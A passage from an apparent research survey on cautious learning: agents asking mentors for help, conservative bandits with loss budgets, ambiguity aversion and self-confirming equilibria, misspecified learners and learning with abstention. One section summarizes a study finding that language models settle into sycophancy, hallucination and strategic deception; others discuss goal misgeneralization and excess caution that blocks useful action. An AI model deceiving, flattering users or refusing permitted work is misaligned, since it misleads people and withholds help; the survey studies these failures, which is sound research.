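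One remedy is for the learner to be optimistic about the expert. The algorithm that Montreuil and colleagues propose estimates how much of the observed error could come from its own unfinished correction, and keeps consulting an expert whose corrected answers might still be worth the fee. Under their assumptions, its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. On four test streams, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. Optimism is much safer here than in the Heaven or Hell problem, because asking too early spoils only one forecast. In the temperature example, the cost of that round is 11 instead of 4, but the learner can still do well in later rounds.

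### Novelty that the learner does not notice

The similarity-based guarantees assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a new situation is from old ones. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how agents cope without that ability. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When it was placed randomly in the test, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

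In one experiment, an agent could request its next move from a second agent, trained on the new levels, whenever it was unsure of its own choice. This always worked better than no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation did about as well as asking at random, and these requests had no apparent connection with the misplaced coin.

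To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the game's images, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the game. It asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running to the right had always been enough. If so, it would not register a level with a misplaced coin as unfamiliar, and a rule of asking in unfamiliar situations would not help.

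Newer tests have not removed the problem. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarizes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules did best. One was to ask when the agent gave even its most likely action a low probability, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than flipping a coin at the start of the level to decide whether to ask. Plaut notes that the fixed-probability rule succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. If the wall were deadly, help would often come too late.

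Language models may notice some gaps in their knowledge more easily. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents that can ask a person questions while they work on programming tasks. The agents often failed to detect an ambiguity or to act on it. Training that rewarded well-aimed questions improved both their judgement about when to ask and their success at the tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved their questions in software engineering, and vice versa. However, a model can read an ambiguous instruction in the text, whereas the CoinRun agent had no representation of what had changed.

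### What asking costs

Help takes somebody's time, and an agent can need a lot of it to perform nearly perfectly. In *ENCP* (2026), a simulated agent navigates by following instructions in words, and asks for help when it cannot narrow down its next move enough. Without help it succeeds in 71.2% of episodes. Asking at 6.4% of steps raises this to 76.9%, asking at 32.3% raises it to 91.1%, and asking at 68.7% raises it to 98.8%. The simulated helper never made a mistake, so success rates with a human helper would probably be lower.

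Better-timed requests for help can reduce the burden on supervisors. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned to estimate how well it could manage alone and how much a person's intervention would help. In a user study, this improved the robot's exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload, though the participants were few and mostly novices.

Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor. People may also respond too slowly, so an agent needs something safe to do while it waits. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work unless they can supervise them at least partly, but that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. An agent without a mentor can still decline to act in unfamiliar situations. But Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* that if every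 situation the agent meets is far from anything familiar, it has no safe place to start exploring, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss will shrink to zero.

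## The view that trials can be paid for from a limited loss budget

Many learners have no mentor but have an established way of acting that earns a steady reward. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a manager whose company earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that a different page would earn more. The company needs cash, so its total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the present page would have earned. A standard bandit algorithm experiments heavily at first and could soon break that limit. Wu and colleagues propose treating the permitted 10% loss as a budget for trials.

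### Saving up for a trial

The present page is the baseline policy. If it pays μ₀ per round on average and the option chosen in round s pays μ(s), the learner must ensure that

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

in every round t, where α is the share it may lose. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Only average payoffs count, so bad luck with a good option doesn't break the limit.

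The algorithm, Conservative UCB, goes through three steps in each round.

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for the value of each option, and proposes the option with the highest upper bound, as UCB1 would.
2. It calculates what the budget would be after playing the proposal, if the proposal and every alternative it has already tried were worth only their lower bounds.
3. If the result is not negative, it plays the proposal. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

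The learner is therefore optimistic about what to test and pessimistic about whether it can afford the test.

Suppose the baseline pays 0.5 and α is 0.1. A baseline round earns 0.5 when the limit requires only 0.45, so it saves 0.05. An option that the learner has never tried might pay 0, so a trial could cost 0.45. Nine baseline rounds pay for one trial, and the first trial comes in round 10. In general, a trial takes

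(1 − α) / α

baseline rounds, however much the baseline pays. That is 99 rounds if α is 0.01 and 999 if it is 0.001. If α is 0, the baseline saves nothing and the trial never comes.

In this model, caution becomes a pessimism trap for a learner with n rounds when α is below 1/n, because the learner runs out of time before its loss budget is large enough for a trial. For any α above 0, a learner that runs for long enough will get its trial. Wu and colleagues note that if α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total exploration budget stays constant however long the run.

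One trial is rarely enough to judge an option, so the learner needs a loss budget that covers many. Suppose the only new option has an average reward of 0.6. With a 5% chance of error, Wu and colleagues' confidence interval extends √(2·log(20s³)/s) to either side of the observed average after s trials. If the observed average stays at 0.6, the lower bound remains at 0 for the first 92 trials, and the learner needs nine baseline rounds to cover each one. Then the lower bound starts to rise. The learner applies it to past trials as well, so they count for less against the budget than they did at first. The total counted against the budget peaks at about 73 after some 640 trials, and about 1,470 baseline rounds are enough to cover it. After that, the learner never needs the baseline again. It has lost 0.1 in each of those baseline rounds, or 147 in total, while a learner that never tried the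 new option would lose 100,000 over a million rounds.

### The price of the limit

Wu and colleagues prove that with K alternatives to the baseline, regret over n rounds is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows roughly like the logarithm of n. The first term is what UCB would lose without any limit. The second is the price of caution, and cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times as large. A simpler plan is to play the baseline at the start until the budget covers everything UCB might later lose. In the worst case, that plan multiplies the unconstrained regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

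No algorithm can avoid the extra cost entirely. Wu and colleagues show that, unless the baseline's payoff is very close to 0 or 1, any algorithm that respects the limit has an expected regret on some problem of at least the larger of

K/(51.5·αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2.

This matches what Conservative UCB achieves, apart from constants and the factor L, and it holds even if the algorithm only has to meet the limit in the last round.

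In simulations, though, much of the added regret comes from loose estimates and little from the limit itself. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of the algorithm that checked the limit using the true payoffs. It had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while the ordinary version had far more. The paper then introduces a learner that uses a tighter bound on past rewards. If the most promising option fails the limit check, this learner considers other options before falling back on the baseline. The paper reports that it cut regret by more than half even on the problem where it helped least, out of 70 simulated.

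Garcelon and colleagues also relax the limit so that the learner has to meet it only at fixed checkpoints, as when a manager looks at the figures every few days. With a checkpoint every ten rounds, the learner in the example could try the new option in round 1 and make up the loss over the next nine. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the limit adds nothing to the regret bound.

### What the baseline can and cannot teach

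A website may have thousands of advertisements to choose from, and building up enough loss budget to test each one separately would take too long. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its known features, with weights that the learner has to estimate. Trying one advertisement then teaches the learner about others with similar features. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, otherwise works much like Conservative UCB. The number of rounds in which it uses the baseline has an upper limit that does not depend on how long it runs.

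Kazerouni and colleagues assume at first that the learner knows the baseline's reward, since a company usually has plenty of records of its current practice. They show, as do Wu and colleagues, that the learner can manage without this knowledge and not do much worse. But the records cover only what the baseline has done. If a site has always shown text advertisements, its records may be very good for predicting how the next text advertisement will perform but useless for pictures.

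Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, measured how much this matters. The simulated learners had 20 past observations, 200 rounds to play and an α of 0.05. One learner counted each trial against the loss budget at its worst plausible value and never revised that value. It fell back on the baseline in 19.4% of rounds when the past observations covered varied options, and in 91.8% when they all came from the baseline. Recalculating the values of earlier trials using new evidence reduced these figures to 0.5% and 12.1%. In the earlier example with one new option, a learner that never revised these values would need about 4,500 baseline rounds instead of 1,470. Cheng's simulations all use stable payoffs that fit the linear model. If the baseline's payoff drifted, the learner could misjudge how much loss budget it had built up.

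Playing the baseline may also teach the learner nothing. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that show a user two items and observe only which one the user prefers, the kind of feedback that developers use to fine-tune language models. A learner that has run out of budget could show the baseline item twice, but the user's choice would then be random, and the learner would stop learning just when it was most uncertain. Deb and colleagues therefore pair the baseline item with whichever promising item would make the comparison most informative. This always respects their limit, because the limit counts only the better item of each pair. That is reasonable if a user can ignore a poor second answer, but it doesn't protect against an answer that does harm by being shown.

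Deb and colleagues also prove that CLUCB's safety check can fail badly with such feedback. A comparison measures how much better one item is than another, but not how good either is. The learner's lower bound on its total reward can therefore stay too low to pass the check however much data it collects, and it may keep playing the baseline forever. Its regret can then grow in proportion to time even though α is above 0. So a loss budget lets a learner move beyond the baseline only if the learner can tell how much of the budget is left.

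### A budget that never grows

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) objects that an algorithm can satisfy the (1 − α) limit and still lose an amount proportional to αT over T rounds, so total losses can grow with time. A designer might prefer to cap the total loss relative to the baseline at a fixed amount B.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, prove that such a cap can bring back the trap. In their example, the baseline always plays one option, and the other is either slightly better or slightly worse. Suppose the learner's expected loss against the baseline is never more than B when the other option is worse. If B is at least 1 and below √T/30, then in some case where the other option is better, the learner's regret is at least

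T/(330·B).

With a B of 10, this is about 300 over a million rounds and about 3,000 over ten million. The reason is that detecting a difference of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. If the new option is worse, the learner loses ε on each trial, or about 1/ε over the whole test. A loss budget of B is therefore too small to detect differences much smaller than 1/B, and the learner loses something in every later round from any such difference it fails to detect.

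The result does not apply if the baseline tries every option with some probability, because following such a baseline already produces evidence about the alternatives. For that case, Hu and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected loss against the baseline grows only like the logarithm of T, while its regret grows roughly like the square root of T.

A fixed budget is even more restrictive if the learner cannot return to the baseline, the case *SHPRR* (2026) considers. The learner then regains budget only from rewards above the baseline's average. With a baseline average of 0.5 and a budget of 2, four rewards of 0 at the start would use up the whole budget.

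### When a trial changes what comes next

Outside bandit problems, a bad trial can also reduce the rewards of later rounds. A shop that tries smaller orders may start the next month with empty shelves, and returning to its old ordering policy won't immediately restore its income. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that playing the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget right away. Their algorithm plans whole stretches of behaviour, and before trying a new policy, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the policy's reward, including the effect of starting from an unfavourable state.

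With this precaution, regret still grows only like the square root of the number of steps T, as it would without a limit, but the learner may follow the baseline for on the order of √T steps. In a simulated stockroom with space for six items, the learner stayed within the limit at every α that Garcelon and colleagues tried, though it took longer to leave the baseline when α was small. An unconstrained learner often broke the limit early. The proof assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, which means it can recover from any loss.

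Some losses should not be set against earlier gains even if recovery is possible. A robot that has walked safely a hundred times has not earned the right to one serious fall. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward of every single episode, such as one walk from start to finish, to reach a minimum. The learner can't save anything from one episode to the next. It can still explore by mixing policies at random. If the baseline is worth 0.5, the minimum is 0.45 and a new policy might be worth 0, the learner can use the new policy with a probability of 10%, because

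0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

If the learner picks the baseline with probability λ, an average of λ/(1 − λ) baseline episodes come before each trial. At λ = 0.9, that is nine episodes, just as with saving. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar mixture to keep costs within limits in every episode.

Li and colleagues' main algorithm follows the baseline for part of an episode and the new policy for the rest, mixing the two at one step if necessary. The limit adds regret of at most the order of 1/κ² when κ, the gap between the baseline's value and the minimum, is small. Halving the gap can therefore quadruple the extra regret, and the guarantee fails if there is no gap. In one of their simulations, another algorithm, OptPess-LP, always followed the baseline, although the limit allowed exploration and the other three algorithms explored.

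These limits apply to an average over the learner's random choices. In the one episode in ten that uses the new policy, the robot may well fall. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires the action chosen in each round to itself have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. For any α below 1, the learner therefore cannot try an option whose expected reward might be 0 unless evidence about related options first rules out that possibility.

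### Harm that no budget covers

Suppose that the untried option might permanently end all reward. After n baseline rounds at 0.5, the learner has earned 0.5n. With α at 0.1, the limit requires it to have earned at least 0.45N by the end of a run of N rounds. The learner can therefore take the risk only after completing 90% of its run, which means waiting until round 901 in a run of 1,000. If the run has no end, it can never take the risk at any α below 1, because the finite reward it has accumulated cannot offset an endless loss. If the option is in fact harmless and better than the baseline, such a learner is in a pessimism trap, and raising α within that range will not get it out.

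Waiting until the end of the run makes sense only if lost reward is the only harm. A hospital that can afford to lose 10% of its annual revenue still may not run a fatal experiment at the end of the year. The learner must also know that the loss might be permanent. Conservative UCB assumes that a trial can lose no more than one round's reward, so it would try the option in round 10.

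## Does more caution always mean more lasting errors?

Mentors, loss budgets and bonuses for unfamiliar options all give a learner evidence it would not have collected alone. They correct for excess caution only if caution was what kept the learner from collecting that evidence. A learner may also leave an option untried because it gives little weight to later rounds, or because its model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true. The 2015 theorem on self-confirming equilibrium seems to point to caution as the cause, since under the theorem's conditions greater aversion to unknown odds never removes a stable error and may add new ones. Later work has tested how much this result depends on those conditions.

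### How much patience it takes to overcome fear

In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli and colleagues study learners that dislike unknown odds but value information. Their main example is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportion. In each round the learner bets on black or on yellow, gets 1 if it wins, and sees only whether it won. It thinks yellow balls are equally likely to make up two thirds, one third, or none of the urn. If it bets on black, it wins a third of the time and learns nothing about yellow.

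The learner can bet on black forever, or it can bet on yellow once, stay with yellow if it wins, and return to black for good if it loses. For an ambiguity-neutral learner, the first bet on yellow has the same expected payoff as a bet on black, because on average yellow also wins a third of the time. Any concern for later rounds is then enough to justify trying yellow.

An averse learner gives up some value in the first round by trying yellow. If φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α again means more aversion, a learner with α = 1 values the first bet on yellow at 0.297, which is 0.037 less than a bet on black. In each later round, the plan that includes the trial is worth 0.402, or 0.069 more than black. The trial is therefore worthwhile if each round counts for at least 0.35 times as much as the one before. This threshold rises to 0.75 when α is 5 and to 0.87 when α is 10. Whether the learner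 tries yellow therefore depends on both its aversion and its patience, and enough of either can offset the other.

Suppose yellow balls do make up two thirds of the urn. A learner that tries yellow once has a one-in-three chance of losing that bet, after which it goes back to black and misses a third of a point in every later round. A learner too cautious to try yellow at all is certain to miss that third of a point every round.

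Battigalli and colleagues prove that if only one option has unknown odds, a learner can settle on the same set of choices at every level of aversion. Aversion does change how often the learner settles on the wrong choice, which the 2015 theorem does not capture. Given the same patience and initial beliefs, an averse learner stops experimenting no later than a neutral one, and whenever the averse learner ends up with the best option, so does the neutral one. For learners that consider only the current round, the same comparison holds between any two degrees of aversion.

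More caution can make errors last even though a learner that dislikes unknown odds has more reason to find out what they are. Battigalli and colleagues agree that such a learner would typically pay more to have the uncertainty removed. But in these problems it can't buy the information and can get it only by choosing the option it dislikes.

### A case where the bold learner gets stuck

With two unfamiliar options, more caution can lead to fewer lasting errors. In another example from the same paper, a learner can bet aggressively, bet conservatively, or not bet and receive 4.2 for certain. The world is either good or bad, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. The aggressive bet pays 10 or nothing, with a 90% chance of paying 10 in the good world and a 10% chance in the bad one. The conservative bet always pays 5 in the good world and 4 in the bad one. The learner considers only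 the current round when choosing.

A neutral learner starts with the aggressive bet because it is worth 5 on average, while the conservative bet is worth 4.5. Even if the world is good, the aggressive bet has a one-in-ten chance of returning nothing. If that happens, the learner lowers its probability that the world is good to 10%, and now values the aggressive bet at 1.8 and the conservative one at 4.1. Both are below the 4.2 it gets each round without betting, so it stops betting permanently, even though the aggressive bet would average 9.

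An averse learner with α = 1 values the aggressive bet at 1.69 and the conservative one at 4.38, so it starts with the conservative bet. It learns from the payoff of 5 that the world is good, and it bets aggressively from then on. Its caution helped because the conservative bet was also the more informative one. Battigalli and colleagues think this combination is unlikely in practice, though a small pilot as informative as a full launch would have the same structure.

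The neutral learner stays stuck because it is impatient. After its unlucky round, a single conservative bet would earn it 0.1 less than not betting, but would have a one-in-ten chance of raising its average reward by 4.8 in every later round. The bet is worthwhile if each round counts for more than about 0.17 times as much as the one before, so even a little concern for the future would be enough to get the learner unstuck.

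### When more fear removes an error

The 2015 theorem concerns agents that make one choice each time they play. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail when an agent moves twice in one play, because the agent must then predict its own second move.

In the example, the agent can stay out and get 4. If it goes in, half the time the game ends at once and it gets nothing. Otherwise it can take a sure 9 or guess another player's move, which gives it 36 if the guess is right and 1 if wrong. The agent thinks all the other players make the same move, but considers the two possible moves equally likely.

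The first agent is moderately averse. Its φ is the square root for payoffs from 1 to 36 and falls more steeply below 1, reaching −1 at a payoff of one half. Once inside, the agent values guessing at (½·√36 + ½·√1)² = 12.25, which is more than the 9 it could take instead, so it would guess. From outside, the plan to go in and guess has an expected payoff of 18 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The agent values that plan at about 2.6 and stays out. Going in to take the 9 would be worth 4.5, but the agent knows it wouldn't keep to that plan.

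If the agent is more averse, so that φ is hardly higher at 36 than at 9, guessing is worth only about 4 to it, and once inside it would take the 9. Going in would then earn it 4.5 on average, so it no longer stays out. Battigalli and colleagues show that no belief consistent with its experience would keep it outside. Staying out was a mistake, since the other players do all make the same move and the right guess would have earned 18 on average. More aversion removed the mistake by changing what the agent expected to do once inside. A moderately averse agent that could commit in advance to taking the 9 would also go in.

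The older result still holds in games where nobody moves more than once, and in games without chance events where everyone in the same role plays the same way. Battigalli and colleagues also prove that, if agents observe their payoffs, every outcome that is stable among neutral agents remains stable among averse ones. Making neutral agents averse therefore never removes a stable error they could already make, but increasing aversion from a moderate to a high level may remove an error that the moderate level had created.

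### Fear that every model is wrong

All the agents so far trust that one of their models is true. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, drops this assumption. For each model q that the agent takes seriously, it also considers every alternative p, at a cost c(p, q) that grows as p departs from q. Under q, it values action a at

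min over p of [ U(a, p) + c(p, q) ].

Here U is the expected payoff. The lower the cost, the more weight the agent gives to the possibility that q is wrong. If the agent has several models, it then combines their values in a step that can include ambiguity aversion.

Formenti's counterexample to the 2015 theorem needs only one model. A risky action yields 1 if the opponent plays Left and 0 if the opponent plays Right, while a safe action yields 1/2 either way.

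1. The opponents always play Left, and the agent sees their moves. The only belief that fits its evidence is that Left is certain.
2. The agent still considers alternatives in which Left has a lower probability p, at a cost of k(1 − p)². The risky action is worth the minimum of p + k(1 − p)².
3. If k is 1, the minimum is at p = ½, and the risky action is worth ½ + ¼ = 0.75. This is more than the safe action pays, so the agent keeps to the risky one.
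4. If k is 0.4, the minimum is at p = 0, and the risky action is worth 0.4. The agent now prefers the safe action, and the old equilibrium is gone.

The 2015 proof relies on the familiar option keeping the same value as aversion increases. Formenti's agent remains uncertain about the familiar option even when its record is perfect, so more aversion lowers the value it assigns to that option, while the value of the safe alternative stays at one half.

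In the equilibrium that disappears here, the agent's belief was correct and its action was the best reply, so the example doesn't show that fear cures errors. It shows a different kind of damage, in which the more fearful agent would give up half a point a round if the opponents kept playing Left. More evidence wouldn't help, because the agent's belief already agrees with everything it sees.

The theorem holds again if the agent observes its own payoffs and, when it values an action under some model, considers only alternatives that predict the same observations from that action. In the example, the agent would see the opponent's move, so the second condition excludes every p below 1, and the risky action is worth 1 whatever k is. Formenti points out that agents who meet these conditions behave as if they no longer feared misspecification, although they may still be unsure which of their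 models is best.

Better feedback has a more predictable effect than a change in caution. Suppose that, after any action, one kind of feedback lets the agents infer everything that another kind would, and perhaps more. Formenti proves that every equilibrium under the richer feedback is also an equilibrium under the poorer one, whatever the agents' attitudes to uncertainty. Richer feedback can therefore remove stable states but never add any, because the agents' beliefs have to fit more facts. A designer can get this effect by showing a learner more of what would have happened, whereas making the learner more or less cautious may add stable states or remove them.

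### Errors that trials do not correct

Formenti's agents suspect that their models are wrong. Esponda and Pouzo proposed Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016 for learners whose models are wrong and who don't suspect it. The learner acts optimally given its beliefs, as in a self-confirming equilibrium, but the condition on beliefs is weaker. Every model it believes possible must be among those that come closest to the data its own conduct produces. The misfit of a model θ is

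K(θ) = sum over actions a of [ share of rounds with a × D(a, θ) ],

where D(a, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what really follows action a and what θ predicts. This is the average logarithm of the true probability of an outcome divided by the probability that the model gave it, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. A self-confirming equilibrium requires a perfect match for the action taken. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium the learner may keep seeing results that its model gets wrong, because every other model it can consider does worse.

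Suppose that treatment A is free and succeeds 30% of the time, while treatment B costs 0.2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If a success is worth 1, A is worth 0.3 and B 0.6. The learner assumes that both succeed equally often and tries to estimate their common rate. If it uses only A, it estimates 30%, and values B at 0.1. Now make it use B in one round out of ten. The common rate that fits best is

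0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35,

so it values A at 0.35 and B at 0.15. If it used each treatment half the time, it would estimate 55% and still prefer A by 0.2. This learner need be neither fearful nor impatient, and no number of trials will correct its preference. Only dropping the assumption would do that.

A misspecified learner cannot necessarily settle on every Berk-Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that its long-run behaviour must belong to a narrower class, which they call uniform. For the most robust of these equilibria, some initial beliefs make the learner almost certain to end up there. Initial beliefs can therefore determine long-run behaviour, as they can with the dogmatic prior.

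Wrong assumptions can also make a learner too active. For example, an overconfident team member disappointed by the team's results may blame colleagues and take over more of their work. This can make the results worse and lead the team member to blame colleagues even more.

### Language models with wrong assumptions

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain three failures of language models: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (confidently stating made-up facts) and strategic deception. It treats the model as a learner with a simplified picture of the world, and examines which behaviours could persist given that picture.

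Xu and colleagues use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a looser version of the equilibrium that also allows for behaviour that never settles down. The procedure starts with every action the system could take and discards any that is not a best reply to some belief that fits data the remaining actions could produce. It repeats this step until there are no more actions to discard. If a learner's beliefs come to fit its own data and it acts on them, it will take only the surviving actions in the long run. Xu and colleagues infer that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if all the surviving actions are safe.

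Xu and colleagues trace sycophancy to a picture of the world in which approval and accuracy are the same thing. Suppose, for example, that users are right half the time, and that they approve of 90% of answers that agree with them but only 60% of answers from a model that always tells the truth. A model that equates approval with accuracy will conclude that agreeing is accurate 90% of the time and telling the truth only 60%, when the real figures are 50% and 100%. Giving a thousand more truthful answers would only make it more confident in the wrong figures. Depending on the rewards, they say, sycophancy can then become a stable state or part of an endless cycle. Deception can persist even when the real penalties for it are high, because the system acts on its own beliefs about the risk.

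Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. One set of experiments covered sycophancy, hallucination and a short-sighted form of deception, and another covered strategic deception. When they mapped behaviour across different reward settings, safe behaviour appeared only in narrow regions, surrounded by large regions of stable misbehaviour. The boundaries matched the theory. They conclude that developers should work on what a system can believe as well as what they reward.

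Xu and colleagues also say that their results rule out Nash equilibrium, in which beliefs are correct, as a description of these models. That alone would not establish misspecification, because a learner would also depart from Nash equilibrium if it had the truth among its hypotheses but never collected the evidence for it, or if it did not choose best replies at all. The match between predicted and observed boundaries is better evidence, but it still only shows how the models behave, and the theory explains that behavior by their beliefs.

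This work is about wrong assumptions, not caution. A hallucinating model answers when it should abstain, and a sycophantic one agrees too readily. The results therefore don't directly support the idea that training a model to refuse or abstain makes its errors last. They do suggest that making a cautious model bolder might not correct it if its assumptions are also wrong.

### Telling the causes apart

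An experiment could separate the three causes by starting with learners that all avoid a better option and changing one thing at a time. For example, the square-root agent in the low-stakes matching game avoids the high-stakes game out of fear. The neutral learner stopped betting after one bad result because it was impatient. The learner that assumes two treatments succeed equally often has a misspecified model.

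| Change | Fearful learner | Impatient learner | Misspecified learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the unknown odds with known odds that have the same expected payoff | Takes the option | No change | No change |
| Make later rounds count for more | Tries the option | Makes a test bet | No change |
| Offer to sell the true odds before it chooses | Pays a lot | Pays little | Pays nothing |
| Show what the avoided option would have paid | Corrects its error | Corrects its error | Stays wrong |

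The first change isolates the effect of fear, because it removes the uncertainty without altering what the learner expects to earn. The second, a longer horizon, changes the behavior of both the fearful and the impatient learner, so it is not enough on its own to tell them apart, although a learner that judges by the worst case might not respond at all. The last change isolates the effect of misspecification, provided that the learner never questions the wrong assumption.

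A 2012 experiment by Anderson comes close to the third change. It measured how much people would pay for information about an uncertain option and how much they experimented with it. Battigalli and colleagues report that people experimented less than a neutral learner who valued information as highly would have. Impatience would tend to lower both measures, so the gap between them points to fear. But a wrong assumption could also explain the gap, because people who underestimated how much a trial would teach them would still pay for information while experimenting too little.

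*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) offers a possible template for the last change. It reports a laboratory study of whether people correct base-rate neglect when they keep receiving feedback from which they could learn the best behaviour. An example of this bias is judging a medical test result without considering how rare the disease is. An experimenter could add a second group that received feedback only on the options it chose. If both groups stayed wrong, missing evidence could not be the whole explanation. If only the second group stayed wrong, the experimenter would still need the first two changes to find out whether fear or impatience had kept it from trying other options.

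## Can a learner that abstains still get the evidence it needs?

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank wrongly believes that people who often change jobs are bad risks and refuses them all, it gets no evidence against that belief. An experimenter can show a laboratory learner what would have happened if it had chosen an option it avoided, but nobody can show the bank what a refused applicant would have done, so it seems the bank has to lend to some of them to find out.

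The bank's feedback is censored, but some other learners get full feedback even when they abstain. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. If the computer is unsure, it can wait and still see which branch the program takes, so it can learn however cautious it is.

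Evidence can also come from other sources, such as a mentor or old records. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Learning with Abstention* how to learn from past decisions which cases to treat, which to leave alone and which to abstain on. Their guarantee requires that every kind of case had at least probability κ of getting each treatment. If the bank once approved one in ten job-changers at random, each approved applicant can stand for ten. The bound on regret grows like 1/κ², so it becomes 100 times as large if the bank approved only one in a hundred, and there is no guarantee if the bank never approved any.

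### Ordinary cases mixed with hostile ones

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which a learner sees one case per round and may answer yes, answer no or abstain. Some cases are ordinary, drawn at random from a fixed population. An adversary picks the others, any number of them, to cause errors. Nobody tells the learner which are which, but the correct answers all follow one rule from a known set. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only on an ordinary case. Goel and colleagues have in mind situations such as a doctor facing symptoms outside their knowledge or a self-driving car in unfamiliar weather, where handing over is better than guessing.

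Suppose a program classifies blood samples as positive if a marker exceeds some unknown level. So far it has seen a negative sample at 0.4 and a positive one at 0.7. If it had to answer every time, an adversary could keep sending samples between 0.4 and 0.7 and make it wrong repeatedly. A careful program abstains in that range and answers outside it, so it is never wrong.

Suppose first that the laboratory reports the true result of every sample. A new ordinary sample can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true level than all earlier ordinary samples on its side. The probability that the nth ordinary sample does this is at most 2/n, so over a million rounds the learner abstains needlessly fewer than 30 times on average.

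Now suppose the laboratory reports a result only if the program has answered. The program answers only when it already knows the result, so it learns nothing from the reports. The gap never shrinks, and if ordinary samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the program will always abstain needlessly on 30% of them. A learner that never risks a wrong answer cannot correct its excess caution under this kind of censored feedback.

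Goel and colleagues find the careful program too conservative even with full feedback. If samples can be positive in two separate ranges, a positive range might lie between any two negative samples, so the program would hardly ever answer. They suggest answering when the nearest earlier samples on either side have the same label. This leads to at most two wrong answers, because each one adds to the number of known ranges.

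A learner that knows the population of ordinary cases can apply the same idea much more widely. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm measures how much uncertainty each possible answer would leave, and abstains only if both would leave more than three quarters of it. The learner therefore answers when being wrong would teach it a lot. For the blood test with a single cut-off, it gives at most 48 wrong answers in a million rounds and abstains needlessly at most twice on average. It uses a label only after a wrong answer, so it doesn't need labels after abstentions.

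### An algorithm that has to answer

Usually the learner does not know the population. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) gives an algorithm for this harder problem that works even if no rule in the set fits all the correct answers. Its hypotheses are brackets, which are pairs of rules, one stricter than the other. A bracket answers only where its two rules agree. With censored feedback, a run of T rounds goes as follows.

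1. Abstain for an opening block of about T^(1−α) rounds to collect cases. The designer picks α between 0 and 1.
2. At the start of each later block of the same length, draw up a list of brackets. Every rule in the set must lie within some bracket, and every bracket must give an answer on all the cases seen so far. All brackets start with equal weight.
3. When a new case arrives, add up the weight of the brackets that abstain on it. If their share is above a threshold, abstain and leave the weights alone.
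4. Otherwise, pick one of the remaining brackets at random according to weight and give its answer. When the label arrives, reduce the weight of every bracket that was wrong.

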